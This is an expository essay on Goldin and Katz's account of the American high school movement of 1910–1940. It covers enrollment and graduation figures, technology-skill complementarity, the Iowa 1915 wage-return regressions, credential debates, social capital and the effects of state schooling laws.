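# Goldin and Katz on the American high school movement as a response to technological change

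## The spread of high schools in the United States, 1910 to 1940

The high school movement was the rapid spread of free public secondary schooling in the United States, usually dated 1910 to 1940. Secondary school here means grades nine through twelve, for pupils aged about fourteen to eighteen. Large cities had high schools by the middle of the nineteenth century, and districts were building more well before 1910, but few teenagers finished high school then, compared with about half by 1940.

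Much of what economists know about the spread of high schools comes from Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, both economics professors at Harvard University. They attribute it to new technologies in factories and offices that made schooling pay, and to local communities that were willing to tax themselves for schools.

Goldin's 1998 article *America's Graduation from High School* introduced new state-by-state figures. In *Human Capital and Social Capital*, Goldin and Katz (1999) asked why the farm states of the Midwest moved so early. Human capital means the skills and knowledge that raise what a person can earn or produce. Social capital means the ties and trust that members of a community share, which make collective action easier. In *Why the United States Led in Education*, first circulated in 1997, Goldin and Katz (2009) used differences among American states and cities to explain the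 country's lead over others. Their 2008 book, *The Race between Education and Technology*, set the high school in a longer history of schooling, wages and growth.

### The size and timing of the change

Goldin and Katz (2011) report in *Mass Secondary Schooling and the State* that between 1910 and 1940 enrollment in public and private secondary schools rose from 18 to 71 percent of youths, and the share who graduated rose from 9 to 51 percent. The first rate is the number of pupils divided by the number of fourteen- to seventeen-year-olds. The second is the number of graduates each year divided by the number of seventeen-year-olds. They compare this growth with that of South Korea, one of the fastest modern cases, where the graduation rate from upper secondary school rose from 25 to 88 percent in the three decades after 1954.

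These figures come from records that schools and states compiled at the time. The 1940 federal census was the first to ask adults how much schooling they had, but people overstated it. Goldin (1998), in *Egalitarianism and the Returns to Education during the Great Transformation*, found that about 31 percent of native-born men born in 1910 reported twelve years of school, while the school records imply only about 23 percent. For men born in 1900, the two numbers are 22 and 12 percent. Relying on the census would therefore overstate the initial level of schooling and understate its growth. The school records omit teenagers who stayed on in one-room rural elementary schools, but state officials doubted that those extra years amounted to a secondary education.

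The change was also more abrupt than the national average shows. Outside the South, growth was fastest from 1920 to 1935, and by the late 1930s northern and western states had reached rates that they barely exceeded over the next twenty years.

In 1910 New England led the country, with about 35 percent of youths in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont in high school. California, Oregon and Washington had overtaken it by 1916, with 45 percent enrolled. Then the prairie states caught up, and by 1928 what Goldin and Katz call the "education belt" ran from the Pacific through Utah, Colorado, Nebraska, Kansas and Iowa to Indiana, then resumed in New England after a gap. About 40 percent of youths in the leading regions were graduating by then. *The Human-Capital Century and American Leadership* (Goldin 2001) reports that by 1938 graduation rates there were around 60 percent and enrollment rates above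 80 percent.

Outside the South, the states that lagged in high school graduation were the industrial states of the East. *How America Graduated from High School* (Goldin 1994) compares Idaho, where 45 percent of youths graduated in 1928, with New Jersey, where only 25 percent did, although one might have expected high schools to be cheaper to provide and more useful to their graduates in New Jersey. But New Jersey had factories that hired teenagers. When the Great Depression eliminated those jobs, graduation rates in New Jersey, New York, Pennsylvania and Delaware rose by about 30 percentage points in a decade.

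The South lagged behind the rest of the country throughout the period. Black children there attended segregated schools. In *Education*, an essay for a reference work of historical statistics, Goldin recounts that spending per Black pupil fell relative to spending per white pupil after southern states stripped Black citizens of the vote in the 1890s. Segregation explains only part of the gap, because white southerners also graduated at rates below the national average. The region gained slowly until well after 1940, without the rapid growth seen elsewhere.

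### A school for people who were not going to college

Before 1900, high schools in much of the country existed to get pupils into nearby colleges, and the curriculum reflected this. In 1900, 51 percent of high school students were taking Latin, which colleges required for admission. By 1934 only 16 percent were, while 17 percent took typing, 10 percent bookkeeping and 9 percent shorthand. The many pupils who enrolled after 1910 wanted a school that led directly to a job, and Goldin calls the education they received "schooling for life."

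High schools kept the sciences, modern languages and English at the center of the curriculum, and courses that trained pupils for one particular industrial job mostly failed. Goldin blames poor cooperation between firms and unions, and taxpayers' suspicion that they were subsidizing particular companies. The diploma also still gave access to college, since state universities generally had to accept graduates of any high school that met state standards. A fourteen-year-old could therefore choose high school without having to decide between office work and university.

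As the purpose of high school changed, the share of graduates who continued to some form of higher education fell from 49 percent in 1910 to 25 percent in 1933. (The counts include some who only said they intended to continue.) But the share of all young people going on to higher education rose, because many more of them finished high school. In 1910, 9 percent of youths graduated and about half of those went on, or roughly 4 in every 100 young people. By the mid-1930s, about 40 percent graduated and a quarter of those went on, or about 10 in every 100. High school grew much faster than college, and most of its new pupils meant to end their education there.

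### The lead over Europe

No other country expanded secondary schooling in a similar way for decades, although Europe's main economies started with overall enrollment rates fairly close to the American one. Goldin compared school enrollment among all five- to nineteen-year-olds around 1910 and found that the French rate was 93 percent of the American one, the German 96 percent and the British 82 percent. These countries had already put most of their children through elementary school.

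By the 1930s the United States was three to four decades ahead of Britain and France in schooling beyond the elementary grades. In 1930 no more than 20 percent of older teenagers in Britain, France, Germany or Sweden were enrolled full time in secondary school. As late as 1962, only 15 percent of British seventeen-year-olds were in school, when almost 70 percent of American youths were graduating from high school.

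Income explains only part of the gap in high school enrollment between the United States and Europe. Income per person in Britain in 1929 was about the same as in the American Midwest, where enrollment was around 60 percent. Germany, France and Sweden were about as rich as Virginia or Tennessee, and even the South Atlantic states, which had some of the lowest enrollment rates in the country, enrolled about 38 percent.

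A better objection to the claim of an American lead is that Europeans trained their teenagers in other ways. Many went into apprenticeships or technical programs that combined a job with some hours of class. In Germany and Britain in the mid-1950s, nearly twice as many older teenagers attended part-time technical schools as attended full-time schools of any kind. Goldin's comparison of twelve countries shows that the European totals come close to the American one when these part-time students are included. But a part-time student might attend for only a few hours a week, so a simple headcount overstates how much schooling Europeans received. The American lead was in full-time, general schooling, and its value depends on what general schooling can do that an apprenticeship cannot.

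Goldin uses a small model to explain the choice between school and apprenticeship. An apprentice earns something while learning but learns only one technology, whereas a student earns nothing and pays for school but gains skills that remain useful if the technology changes. If both would earn the same after training when nothing changes, school is the better choice when the probability of a change is greater than the cost of school (forgone apprentice pay plus any fees) divided by the extra earnings the student would have after a change. For example, if school costs $300 in total and the student would earn $1,000 more after a change, school is the better choice when the chance of change is above 30 percent. Moving to a new place has the same effect as a new technology, because it also makes narrow skills less useful.

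About 47 percent of Americans left their county between 1850 and 1860, compared with some 8 percent of people in England and Wales in the following decade. Given this difference in mobility, the American and European school systems may each have suited their own populations, and Europeans who thought the American system wasteful may have been right about Europe. However, the migration figures predate the high school movement by half a century, and the model covers only what a sensible individual would choose, so it doesn't explain who would pay to build the schools.

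### Local control and local money

In the United States, school districts decided how much to tax and spend on schools, whereas in most of Europe central authorities did. Federal officials first counted the districts in 1932 and found almost 130,000, including about 9,000 in Kansas. The great majority were tiny rural districts with only an elementary school, and only about one in five districts had a high school. Not every district was a separate taxing authority, because in some states the county or township set the rates, but thousands of towns still made the decision for themselves.

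Local communities paid for most schooling. In 1925 state and federal governments together supplied just 16 percent of spending on schools from kindergarten through twelfth grade, and the federal share was negligible. States did set standards for teachers and for graduation. They also passed compulsory schooling laws, which had only a modest effect according to Goldin and Katz. Goldin credits the main push for high schools to parents, employers and young people themselves rather than to a national campaign, although there were campaigners, some of them professional propagandists hired by school officials.

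A year of high school cost roughly twice as much per pupil as a year of elementary school, so four years of high school cost about as much as the eight years before them. The gap in the raw national averages for 1918 was wider, at $84.48 per high school pupil and $31.65 per elementary pupil, but Goldin and Katz note that this overstates the difference because states that spent heavily on all their schools also had a larger share of their pupils in high school.

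School spending rose as enrollment grew. State and local spending on elementary and secondary schools went from 0.9 percent of national income in 1910 to about 4.5 percent in 1970. More than half of that rise came before 1925, so the share at least tripled in fifteen years. Longer school years and higher teacher salaries account for part of the increase, but in many places the growth in high school attendance mattered most. Goldin and Katz treat the share of income that a community spent on schools as one measure of its social capital. This is a reasonable description, but it would be circular to use it to explain which places built high schools, and for that they look to other signs of cohesion.

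Goldin thinks the division of American schooling into many small districts itself helped high schools spread. If slightly less than half of a country's voters want public high schools, a single national vote produces none, but district-level votes could produce them in about half of the districts, depending on where the supporters live. Goldin adds that people within a small district tend to have similar incomes and similar views about schooling, which makes them more willing to fund a common school. She acknowledges that, by this argument, centralized countries should have caught up quickly once a majority supported high schools, and that they often did not. She attributes this to several causes, including the persistence of class divisions in Europe.

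### What a family weighed, and what it leaves unexplained

Even in a town with a high school, a teenager could legally leave for a job during most of this period, and the decision depended partly on money. Economists use three terms to analyze this choice. The opportunity cost of schooling is the pay a teenager gives up by staying in school. The wage premium is the gap in pay between a more educated group and a less educated one, such as high school graduates and workers who left after eighth grade. The return to a year of schooling is the percentage by which one more year raises earnings, holding other measured factors constant.

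Goldin and Katz put the choice into a two-period formula. A teenager who goes to work earns *w₁* now and *w₂* later. One who stays in school earns nothing now, pays direct costs *C* for things like books and travel, and later earns a higher wage, *E*. School pays when

(*E* − *w₂*) / (1 + *r*) > *C* + *w₁*

where *r* is the rate at which the family discounts money that arrives later. A poor family that cannot borrow has a high *r*, because it needs the money now. The left side is the gain in later pay that comes with the wage premium, scaled down for the wait. On the right, *w₁* is the opportunity cost, which was high in New Jersey and low in Idaho. A free high school nearby shrinks *C*, and for a farm child who would otherwise have to board in town or pay tuition to another district, that could settle the matter.

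In Iowa in 1915, each year of high school raised a pupil's earnings by about 12 percent. But this gain went mostly to the pupil, while everyone paid the taxes, including people with no children and people whose children had already left school. For that reason, local taxpayers in the nineteenth century had often opposed high schools as a luxury for the few families who could afford to send a child to college. The gains to pupils do not by themselves explain why so many separate places agreed to pay for such a costly service, or why they did so at the same time.

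## How technology raised the demand for high school graduates

According to Goldin and Katz, so many districts acted at about the same time partly because employers had begun sometime before 1890 to value a high school education more. New machines and larger firms created jobs for people who could read a manual, work out a formula or keep accounts, and few people had the schooling for them.

Technology-skill complementarity means that a new technology raises the demand for educated workers relative to others. Skill-biased technical change shifts demand toward more educated workers across the economy. In much of the nineteenth century, technology had the opposite effect.

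### From the artisan's shop to the continuous-process plant

In *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity* (1998), Goldin and Katz describe how manufacturing moved away from artisans' shops, where a skilled worker made nearly the whole product. Between the 1830s and the 1880s, factories replaced many of these shops and split the work of artisans such as shoemakers and gunsmiths into simple tasks that machines and unskilled workers could do. From the 1890s, some industries adopted continuous-process production, in which raw materials go into a machine and come out as finished goods with little handling in between. Early products made this way included cigarettes, paper, soap and canned milk. Makers of chemicals, steel and other liquid or molten products used similar "batch" methods. These plants needed few laborers but did need machinists and mechanics to keep the equipment running.

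Goldin and Katz put this into a model with two activities. Skilled workers (*S*) install and maintain raw equipment (*K*), which gives the plant a stock of working machines (*M*). Unskilled workers (*U*) then use the machines to produce output (*Q*):

*M* = min(*λS*, *κK*)

*Q* = *γU*^*β* × *M*^(1 − *β*)

The first equation means that every machine needs a fixed amount of skilled labor, so buying equipment without hiring mechanics achieves nothing. In the second, *β* is the share of costs that goes to unskilled labor. It is lowest in the artisan's shop, highest in the factory, and in between in the continuous-process plant. A move from shop to factory therefore tends to reduce the demand for skill, even if the factory uses more equipment. A move from factory to continuous process raises that demand because more of the firm's spending goes to machines and the people who maintain them.

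Electricity had a similar effect. Electric motors supplied 23 percent of the horsepower in manufacturing in 1909 and 77 percent in 1929. Conveyors and electric cranes replaced men who had hauled materials by hand, and laborers fell from 23.6 percent of manufacturing workers in 1910 to 14.3 percent in 1940. Machines with their own motors also ran faster and hotter than those driven by belts from a central steam engine, so they needed more maintenance.

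### What the factory records show

Goldin and Katz had no schooling records for individual plants, so they compared industries. They used the 1940 census to calculate what share of men aged 18 to 34 in each manufacturing industry's blue-collar jobs had finished high school, adjusting for age, state and whether the men lived in cities. They then matched 57 industries to the manufacturing censuses of 1909, 1919 and 1929, which recorded capital, power and wages.

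Of these men, 27.6 percent reported at least twelve years of school. The share was 53 percent in aircraft production and 43 percent in both oil refining and dairy products, but only 11 percent in cotton mills and 12 percent in logging. Industries that had used more capital per worker in 1909 had a higher share of graduates in 1940. A difference in capital as large as that between margarine ($5,871 per worker) and lumber ($1,693) was associated with a graduate share about 7 percentage points higher. An 18-point increase in the share of power that came from purchased electricity was associated with another 3.6 points, while total horsepower made no difference.

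In job descriptions that the federal Department of Labor published between 1918 and 1921, electrical firms asked for knowledge of wire sizes and insulation, and paint makers wanted familiarity with chemical formulas. Printers wanted beginners who were good at grammar and spelling, and said some Latin and Greek would help.

The industry comparison measures schooling in 1940, decades after some of the technology arrived, which leaves open the possibility that the graduates came first and firms chose machines to suit them. Goldin and Katz accept that cheaper graduates may have encouraged firms to adopt new technology. But industries with more capital and more purchased electricity already paid higher wages in 1909, when there were few graduates to hire. Those wages may partly reflect workers' stronger bargaining power rather than their skill, though the industries that paid them were also the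 ones with educated workers in 1940.

Goldin and Katz also looked at changes within 256 industries between 1909 and 1919. Managers, clerks and other staff outside production received a growing share of total pay in industries where capital grew faster relative to output. This relationship was stronger than in the 1960s or 1970s. Compared with the 1980s, when computers were spreading, it was stronger in one version of the regression and slightly weaker in another.

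Later research has used geography to separate the effect of electricity from other changes. Early power lines often carried hydroelectric power, and the location of rivers suitable for dams did not depend on how much schooling local people had. *Powering Up productivity*, which compares industries and counties from 1890 to 1940, finds that capital per worker rose and the organization of work changed soon after electrification. This supports the first part of Goldin and Katz's mechanism. The evidence on skill is less clear. *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* (2020) estimates that between 1910 and 1940 electrification raised the share of machine operatives in the average county's workforce by 3.5 percentage points and reduced the share of farmers by 2.9 points. Many operatives did not need a high school education for their jobs, so electricity also created work for people without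 diplomas.

### Offices, and electricity's effect on women's work

Manufacturing employed only about a third of nonfarm workers in 1910, and most high school graduates who did not go to college took office jobs. Railroads, manufacturers, department stores and mail-order houses had grown too large for an owner and a few assistants to manage, so they hired typists, bookkeepers and filing clerks. Goldin reports that clerical workers rose from under 5 percent of nonfarm employees in 1900 to 11 percent in 1920. Employers usually asked office applicants for a diploma or several years of high school, which ordinary factory jobs did not require.

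Office work also mattered for women, whom employers excluded from many skilled manual trades. Vidart (2024), in *Human Capital, Female Employment, and Electricity*, argues that electrification raised the productivity and pay of skilled work, which depended less on physical strength and was therefore more open to women. In her overlapping-generations model, fitted to American data, this mechanism accounts for a quarter of the rise in women's participation in paid work between 1880 and 1940, though the estimate depends on the model's assumptions. She also supports the mechanism with newly digitized records of early electrification. The model reproduces the slow decline in women's hours of housework, so it doesn't require electric appliances to have saved much time.

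### What a year of high school was worth

Goldin and Katz say that between 1890 and 1920, office jobs common among high school graduates paid about twice as much as the jobs people without a high school education usually held. Goldin's detailed figures in the table show how far this was true. Each figure is average office pay divided by the average pay of production workers of the same sex.

| Years | Male clerks | Female clerks | Male clerks and supervisors |
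|---|---|---|---|
| 1890–95 | 1.69 | 1.89 | 2.39 |
| 1909–14 | 1.67 | 2.01 | 2.35 |
| 1919 | 1.20 | 1.53 | 1.82 |
| 1923–29 | 1.11 | 1.48 | 1.62 |
| 1939 | 1.15 | 1.56 | 1.66 |

"Twice as much" is a fair description of the years before the First World War, but by 1919 the gap had already narrowed sharply.

Pay by occupation is only a rough guide to the value of schooling, because some people without high school did well in business and some graduates worked in factories. The 1915 Iowa State Census gives more direct evidence. It covered every resident's schooling, occupation and earnings, 25 years before the federal census did, with each person's answers recorded on one index card. Goldin and Katz collected a sample from three large cities and eight counties without a large city.

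They then ran regressions for people in nonfarm jobs, with the logarithm of annual earnings in 1914 as the outcome. The regressions counted years of elementary school, high school and college separately, and held constant race, birthplace and the number of years since a person would have left school. For men aged 18 to 70, each year of high school added 10.4 log points to earnings. It added 11.9 for men aged 18 to 34 and 12.5 for unmarried women of the same ages. (A log point is a unit for proportional gaps, and for small gaps it is about one percent.)

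At 11.9 log points a year, four years of high school come to 47.6 log points. Since *e* raised to the power 0.476 is about 1.61, a young man with four years of high school earned about 61 percent more than a similar man with none. The same calculation gives 52 percent for men of all ages and 65 percent for young women. For scale, men in production jobs averaged $641 nationally in 1909, and 61 percent of that is about $390 a year. The figure for young men is also close to the 67 percent gap between male clerks and production workers in 1909–14, which comes from entirely different records.

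Extra years in elementary school did not substitute for high school. For young men, each year in a rural common school up to the ninth raised earnings by 7.0 log points, but each later year added only 0.9. In the graded grammar schools of the towns, the gains were 10.1 and 2.7. The estimates for the later years are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Some of these pupils were repeating grades, but rural teenagers still lost potential earnings when there was no high school nearby.

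Young men who had attended a business school earned about 32 percent more than otherwise similar men, and young women about 61 percent more, before deducting fees. Most had attended for no more than a few years, and many were bookkeepers or stenographers. These returns help explain why high schools added commercial courses.

### The race between education and technology

The pay gap shrank after 1910 because the supply of graduates was growing too. Technology alone should have kept widening it. In 1975, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described the wage structure as a race between technology and access to education, and Goldin and Katz used this idea to explain American wages over more than a century.

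The version that Katz (2025) sets out in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* starts from a production function, an equation that relates total output to the labor used:

*Q* = [*α*(*aS*)^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)(*bU*)^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *S* is the amount of skilled labor, such as high school graduates, and *U* is the amount of unskilled labor. *a* and *b* measure how productive each group is with the available technology, and *α* is the share of work activities allocated to skilled labor. *ρ* determines the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), which measures how easily employers can replace one group with the other.

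If firms pay workers what one more of them would add to output, the logarithm of the wage premium is

ln(*wₛ*/*wᵤ*) = [*D* − ln(*S*/*U*)] / *σ*

where *D* = *σ* ln(*α*/(1 − *α*)) + (*σ* − 1) ln(*a*/*b*) is the relative demand for skill. Technology raises *D* when it gives skilled workers a larger share of the tasks. It also does so when it makes them relatively more productive, provided that *σ* is above 1. Taking changes over time gives the main result:

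change in log premium = (growth of relative demand − growth of relative supply) / *σ*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *σ* is 2 and that graduates start with a premium of 60 log points, so they earn 82 percent more. Over a decade, relative demand for them grows by 20 log points and relative supply by 50. The premium changes by (20 − 50)/2 = −15 log points, to 45, and graduates now earn 57 percent more. If supply had grown by only 10 log points, the premium would have risen by 5. Technology favored graduates by the same amount in both cases, so a falling premium doesn't mean employers stopped needing them.

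### The fall of the premium before 1940

Goldin calculates that the high school premium fell by 37 log points between the early 1890s and 1939. She uses the ratio for male clerks and supervisors, which fell from 2.39 to 1.66, because many clerks were later promoted. Including supervisors makes little difference, since the table implies a fall of about 39 log points for male clerks alone. The fall for female clerks was only about 19 log points.

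Most of the decline in the premium for office work came between 1914 and the mid-1920s. Goldin attributes the lasting change mainly to the supply of educated workers, which grew by 16 percent between 1890 and 1910 and by 40 percent in the following decade. Few workers had been to high school at the start, so each new class of graduates increased the supply by a large proportion. The First World War also raised the relative pay of unskilled workers, but only temporarily. Laborers in manufacturing earned 50 percent as much as skilled production workers in 1914, 58 percent in 1919, and 51 percent by 1926, while the premium for office work never recovered.

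Goldin also considers other causes of the fall in the clerical wage premium. Congress restricted immigration in the early 1920s, which reduced the supply of unskilled labor, but the existing workforce was so large that this explains only a small part of the fall. Adding machines made skill at mental arithmetic less valuable, which could have lowered bookkeepers' pay. However, typists used much the same machine in 1925 as in 1895, and their premium fell too. Among women, typists and stenographers earned 2.1 times as much as production workers in 1895, but only 1.64 times as much in 1926. In Britain, by contrast, the clerical premium stayed high until the 1950s, after the country had made secondary schooling free.

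Part of the measured decline has causes other than a lower return to schooling. As more factory workers stayed in school, the education gap between them and office workers narrowed from about four years to three. Factory hours also fell. Goldin calculates that if office hours did not change, correcting for the shorter factory hours would raise the ratio for male clerks in the 1920s from 1.11 to 1.23.

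After the mid-1920s, the premium stayed roughly flat until 1939, although high schools were expanding quickly. In the race model, demand must therefore have grown about as fast as supply. But economists usually infer demand from wages and supply, using an assumed value of *σ*, so the model can fit almost any path of wages if demand moves to match. The factory evidence helps with this problem because it connects demand to particular machines and industries. If *σ* is close to 1, relative demand grows as fast as employers' spending on skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. On that assumption, Goldin and Katz estimate that demand for nonproduction workers in manufacturing grew by about 1.0 log point a year from 1890 to 1929, compared with 1.3 from 1959 to 1989.

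### Ability and family background

The Iowa regressions compare people who chose different amounts of schooling. If more able teenagers, or those with well-connected parents, were more likely to attend high school, some of the 12 percent return reflects those advantages. Goldin and Katz found similar returns when they also controlled for church affiliation, place of residence and the parents' birthplace. These controls account for some differences between families, but not for ability or much of the help a prosperous parent could give a child.

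A better test needs people who got more schooling for reasons unrelated to their talents or families. Clay, Lingwall and Stephens (2021), in *Laws, Educational Outcomes, and Returns to Schooling*, use compulsory attendance laws, which states passed at different times, so that children born in different years or states faced different requirements. Using earnings in the 1940 census, they find that each extra year of school produced by the laws raised earnings by 6.7 to 7.7 percent, with the largest gains near the bottom of the earnings distribution. In an earlier paper, *Do Schooling Laws Matter?*, Clay and colleagues had estimated 11 to 14 percent, so the method is sensitive to the data and to how researchers code the laws.

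These results show that schooling itself raised pay, but they aren't a direct check on the Iowa figure. The laws covered children up to age 14, so they mostly added years of elementary school, and the earnings date from after the high school premium had fallen. The estimates from the laws are more comparable to the returns Goldin and Katz found in ordinary regressions for 1939, and are only slightly lower. Those returns were 8.3 percent for young blue-collar men and about 9 percent for young clerical and sales workers. If ability and family background inflated the Iowa figure in the same proportion, the true return to a year of high school for young men in 1915 would have been around 10 percent.

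### Diplomas as credentials

Even if attending high school raised people's earnings, what they learned there may not have been the reason. An employer with many applicants for a few good jobs might demand a diploma just to shorten the list. In *The Making of an American High School* (1988), the historian David Labaree argued that a diploma from Central High School in Philadelphia was valuable because it was scarce, and lost value as other schools began to issue diplomas too. Cristina Groeger, in *The Education Trap* (2021), finds that schooling in Boston between 1880 and 1940 helped women and the children of immigrants get office jobs, but argues that credentials also helped better-off groups keep the most desirable positions.

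The fall in the premium paid to high school graduates doesn't show whether employers were paying for skills or for scarce certificates, because more graduates means more competition for jobs either way. The low return to extra years of elementary school fits the credential view, since those years didn't lead to a high school diploma, but it could also mean that those years taught little.

Iowa's manual workers provide the best evidence that credentials alone don't explain why high school raised earnings. Among blue-collar men aged 18 to 34, Goldin and Katz found that each year of high school added 11.6 log points to earnings, almost the same as for young men in general. Only 15.7 percent of these men had attended any high school, so few employers of manual workers could have insisted on a diploma. Even in offices, many clerical jobs were open to people who had attended for several years without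 graduating. The argument that diplomas served to ration good jobs is also strongest when the number of those jobs is fixed, but the number of clerical jobs grew quickly.

The Iowa regressions give every year of high school the same value, so they can't show whether the final year, which brought the diploma, paid more than the others. A large jump in pay at graduation would support Labaree and Groeger. Credentials could also have mattered more in Philadelphia and Boston, which had established elites and large firms, than in Iowa's towns.

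To the extent that employers used diplomas to ration jobs, graduates took jobs that other applicants would have gotten, and the country as a whole gained less from high schools than graduates' pay implies. A town would still have had good reason to build a high school, because its children were competing for jobs with children from towns that already had one.

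## Why communities built high schools, and which children gained

Better pay for graduates gave parents a reason to want a high school, but a town could open one only if enough taxpayers agreed to fund it. In *Human Capital and Social Capital*, Goldin and Katz therefore look at both each family's decision about its own teenager and the voters' collective decision about the school.

### How a factory job could tip a family's choice

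In Goldin and Katz's formula, high school is financially worthwhile for a family when the discounted gain in later earnings exceeds the direct costs plus the wages the teenager gives up.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a boy who finishes high school will earn $1,500 more over his working life. His family discounts this later money at 50 percent for the whole wait, so the gain is worth $1,500 / 1.5 = $1,000 to them now. Books and travel cost $100. If the only work in town is odd jobs paying $600 over the four years, school costs $700 in total and he stays in school. Then a factory opens and offers him $1,200 for the same years. School now costs $1,300, so he leaves, even though the diploma would still raise his later earnings by $1,500.

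A poorer family might take him out of school even without the factory. If it can't borrow, and so discounts future money at 150 percent, the $1,500 is worth only $600 now, less than the $700 cost. Goldin and Katz expected wealth to keep children in school partly for this reason, and partly because richer parents could afford education for its own sake.

### Why voters paid for other people's children

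Goldin and Katz describe public funding of high schools as an intergenerational loan, in which older taxpayers pay for the young, who later pay for the next generation. Parents of teenagers often have not reached their peak earnings, and private lenders did little to help them. Established residents could cover the cost through their taxes, and the parents could repay it by continuing to pay school taxes after their children had grown up.

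The arrangement breaks down if each generation stops paying once its own children have finished school. Goldin and Katz think it was most likely to last where people stayed in one place and took an interest in each other, which is why they consider social capital important. In a 1912–13 report, Iowa school officials told childless residents that in old age they would have to rely on someone, "they know not whom, who is today in the public schools." They told landlords who lived in town that a farm would sell better if the advertisement could promise free transportation to a good school, which was a reason to support schools even for a landlord who didn't trust the next generation.

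Large differences in income could defeat the school tax. Poor families that needed their teenagers' wages would not use the high school, and rich families could choose a private one, so both had reason to vote against the tax. Economists call this coalition "the ends against the middle." In a hypothetical town with 30 poor, 45 middle-income and 25 rich voters, the tax would lose by 55 to 45 if everyone voted for their own interest. If ten of the 55 poor and rich voters had middle incomes instead, the tax would win by 55 to 45, even if average income were no higher.

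### States, small towns and Iowa's counties

Goldin and Katz compared high school graduation rates across the 48 states in 1910 and 1928. Rates were higher in wealthier states and lower in states with more manufacturing jobs or more Catholics. In 1928, a Catholic share 10 percentage points higher was associated with a graduation rate nearly 4 points lower, after controlling for the other factors they measured. The rates include private schools, so the omission of Catholic school pupils can't explain this difference. But states with many Catholics also had many immigrants and city dwellers, and the comparison can't separate the effect of religion from the effects of immigration or city living.

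Car ownership had the strongest relationship with graduation in the late 1920s. Goldin and Katz use it to measure how many households were at least moderately well off, which average wealth doesn't show. The states with the most cars per person in 1930 were California, Nevada, Kansas, Nebraska and Iowa, all leaders in the high school movement. States with ten more cars per hundred people had graduation rates about 6 percentage points higher, even after adjusting for average wealth. This fits the idea that passing a school tax required a large middle group of voters. But cars also made it easier for families to get children to distant high schools, which may explain part of the relationship.

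School attendance was highest in the smallest towns. The table shows the percentage of sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds outside the South who attended school full time, meaning they had been to school since the previous September and reported no occupation.

| Type of place | 1910 | 1920 |
|---|---|---|
| Open country | 36.3 | – |
| Villages under 1,000 people | 48.1 | – |
| Towns of 1,000 to 2,500 | 45.7 | 47.3 |
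| Towns of 2,500 to 10,000 | 37.7 | 42.0 |
| Cities of 10,000 to 25,000 | 36.9 | 35.1 |
| Cities of 25,000 to 100,000 | 31.5 | 35.9 |
| Cities of 100,000 to 500,000 | 28.8 | 33.8 |
| Cities of 500,000 or more | 21.3 | 28.2 |

(The 1920 data do not separate villages from open country. Together their rate was 38.7 percent.)

These figures overstate high school attendance because they count anyone who attended school for even a day and include some rural teenagers who were still in elementary school. Iowa's 1915 census, which recorded the type of school, shows a similar pattern. The share of ten- to twenty-year-olds who had ever attended high school ranged from 11 to 31 percent across the state's 99 counties. After adjusting for wealth, income and the makeup of the population, Goldin and Katz found that the share was highest where the most people lived in towns of under 1,700. Their estimates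 imply that the share would be about 10 percentage points higher in a county made up only of such towns than in one made up only of the largest cities.

Small-town counties also had more church congregations per person, which Goldin and Katz take as a sign of community ties. This difference accounts for some of the small-town advantage in current attendance, but little of the advantage in the share who had ever attended.

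Goldin and Katz also found a link between early high schools and later social capital. The political scientist Robert Putnam had built an index of social capital for each state, using recent data on nonprofit organizations, newspaper circulation, voter turnout, membership in associations and trust. Its correlation with high school graduation rates in 1928 was 0.64, or 0.81 without North Dakota and Nevada. Since the index describes the country some sixty years later, it can't show that social capital came first. High schools may have helped create the habits it measures, or early prosperity may have encouraged both. The index correlated at 0.73 with state wealth per person in 1912 (without Nevada), but at only 0.22 with income per person in 1994.

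### Cohesion or a shortage of jobs

Small towns may have had high attendance because teenagers there had little else to do. Farm children could work on the farm and city children could find jobs in factories and shops, but villages had neither kind of work for much of the year. Goldin and Katz say they can't fully separate this explanation from social capital, though they think the evidence favors social capital.

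Goldin and Katz probably give too little weight to the lack of jobs. Graduation rates in the industrial East rose sharply when the Depression eliminated teenagers' factory jobs, and local trust is unlikely to have grown that quickly. In *Skill Formation, Child Labor, and the Schooling Consequences of the World War*, Jaworski, Kitchens and Rodgers (2026) study the opposite case, in which wartime crop prices raised the value of farm work. They find that a doubling of local crop revenue when white farm boys were 11 to 14 reduced their eventual schooling by about 0.4 years, mostly in high school.

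School spending also rose for reasons other than trust between neighbors. After the First World War, fear of German immigrants led cities with many residents of German descent to increase school spending more than other cities did. Schmick and Shertzer (2026) use this difference in *The Impact of Early Investments in Urban School Systems* to estimate the effects of spending. They estimate that higher spending explains about 40 percent of the rise in schooling among urban white men born between 1895 and 1913, and that it raised wages most for the sons of blue-collar workers.

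The evidence on older residents is also mixed. If high schools depended on an intergenerational loan, states with a larger share of people aged 65 and over might have supported them more strongly. In 1910, each additional percentage point in that share was associated with a graduation rate about 2 points higher. But from 1910 to 1928, each additional point in the initial share was associated with about 1.7 points less growth in the graduation rate. Long-settled states may have built their high schools early and had less room to grow. A state can also have a large share of older people because its young people have left, not because its communities are stable. The share of older people therefore doesn't help explain why high schools spread so quickly after 1910.

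### What state laws added

State governments also gave local voters a reason to build high schools. In 1913, after several failed attempts, Iowa's legislature gave every young person in the state the right to attend high school for free. A district without a high school now had to pay tuition to a district that had one. Many taxpayers decided that if they had to pay anyway, they might as well have their own school, and the number of high schools in Iowa rose.

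Nebraska passed the earliest of these free tuition laws in 1895. The law was unconstitutional, but in 1907 the state passed a version that met the objection, and by the mid-1920s almost every state with a large rural population had a similar law. These laws weaken the idea that each community chose freely to support a high school. Once Iowa's law was in place, a district that voted against building a high school could no longer avoid paying to educate its teenagers.

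Laws that required teenagers to attend school had less effect. A typical state law in the 1920s required attendance from age seven to sixteen. But a fourteen-year-old with six years of schooling could leave for a job, and anyone who had completed eight years could leave without one. Between 1925 and 1934, only two states had laws strict enough to force teenagers into high school.

Goldin and Katz estimated the effect of these laws by comparing changes in each state's laws with changes in its high school enrollment from 1910 to 1938, adjusting for national trends and differences between states. The laws account for 3.4 points of the 50.4-point rise in enrollment, or 6 to 7 percent. Their earlier estimate was no more than 5 percent. Nearly half of the effect came from laws on continuation schools, which working teenagers attended for a few hours a week. Employers had to release these teenagers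 during the workday, which made them more expensive to hire. By the same method, the growth of car ownership accounts for 21 points of the rise in enrollment, although car ownership here is a proxy for rising prosperity in general.

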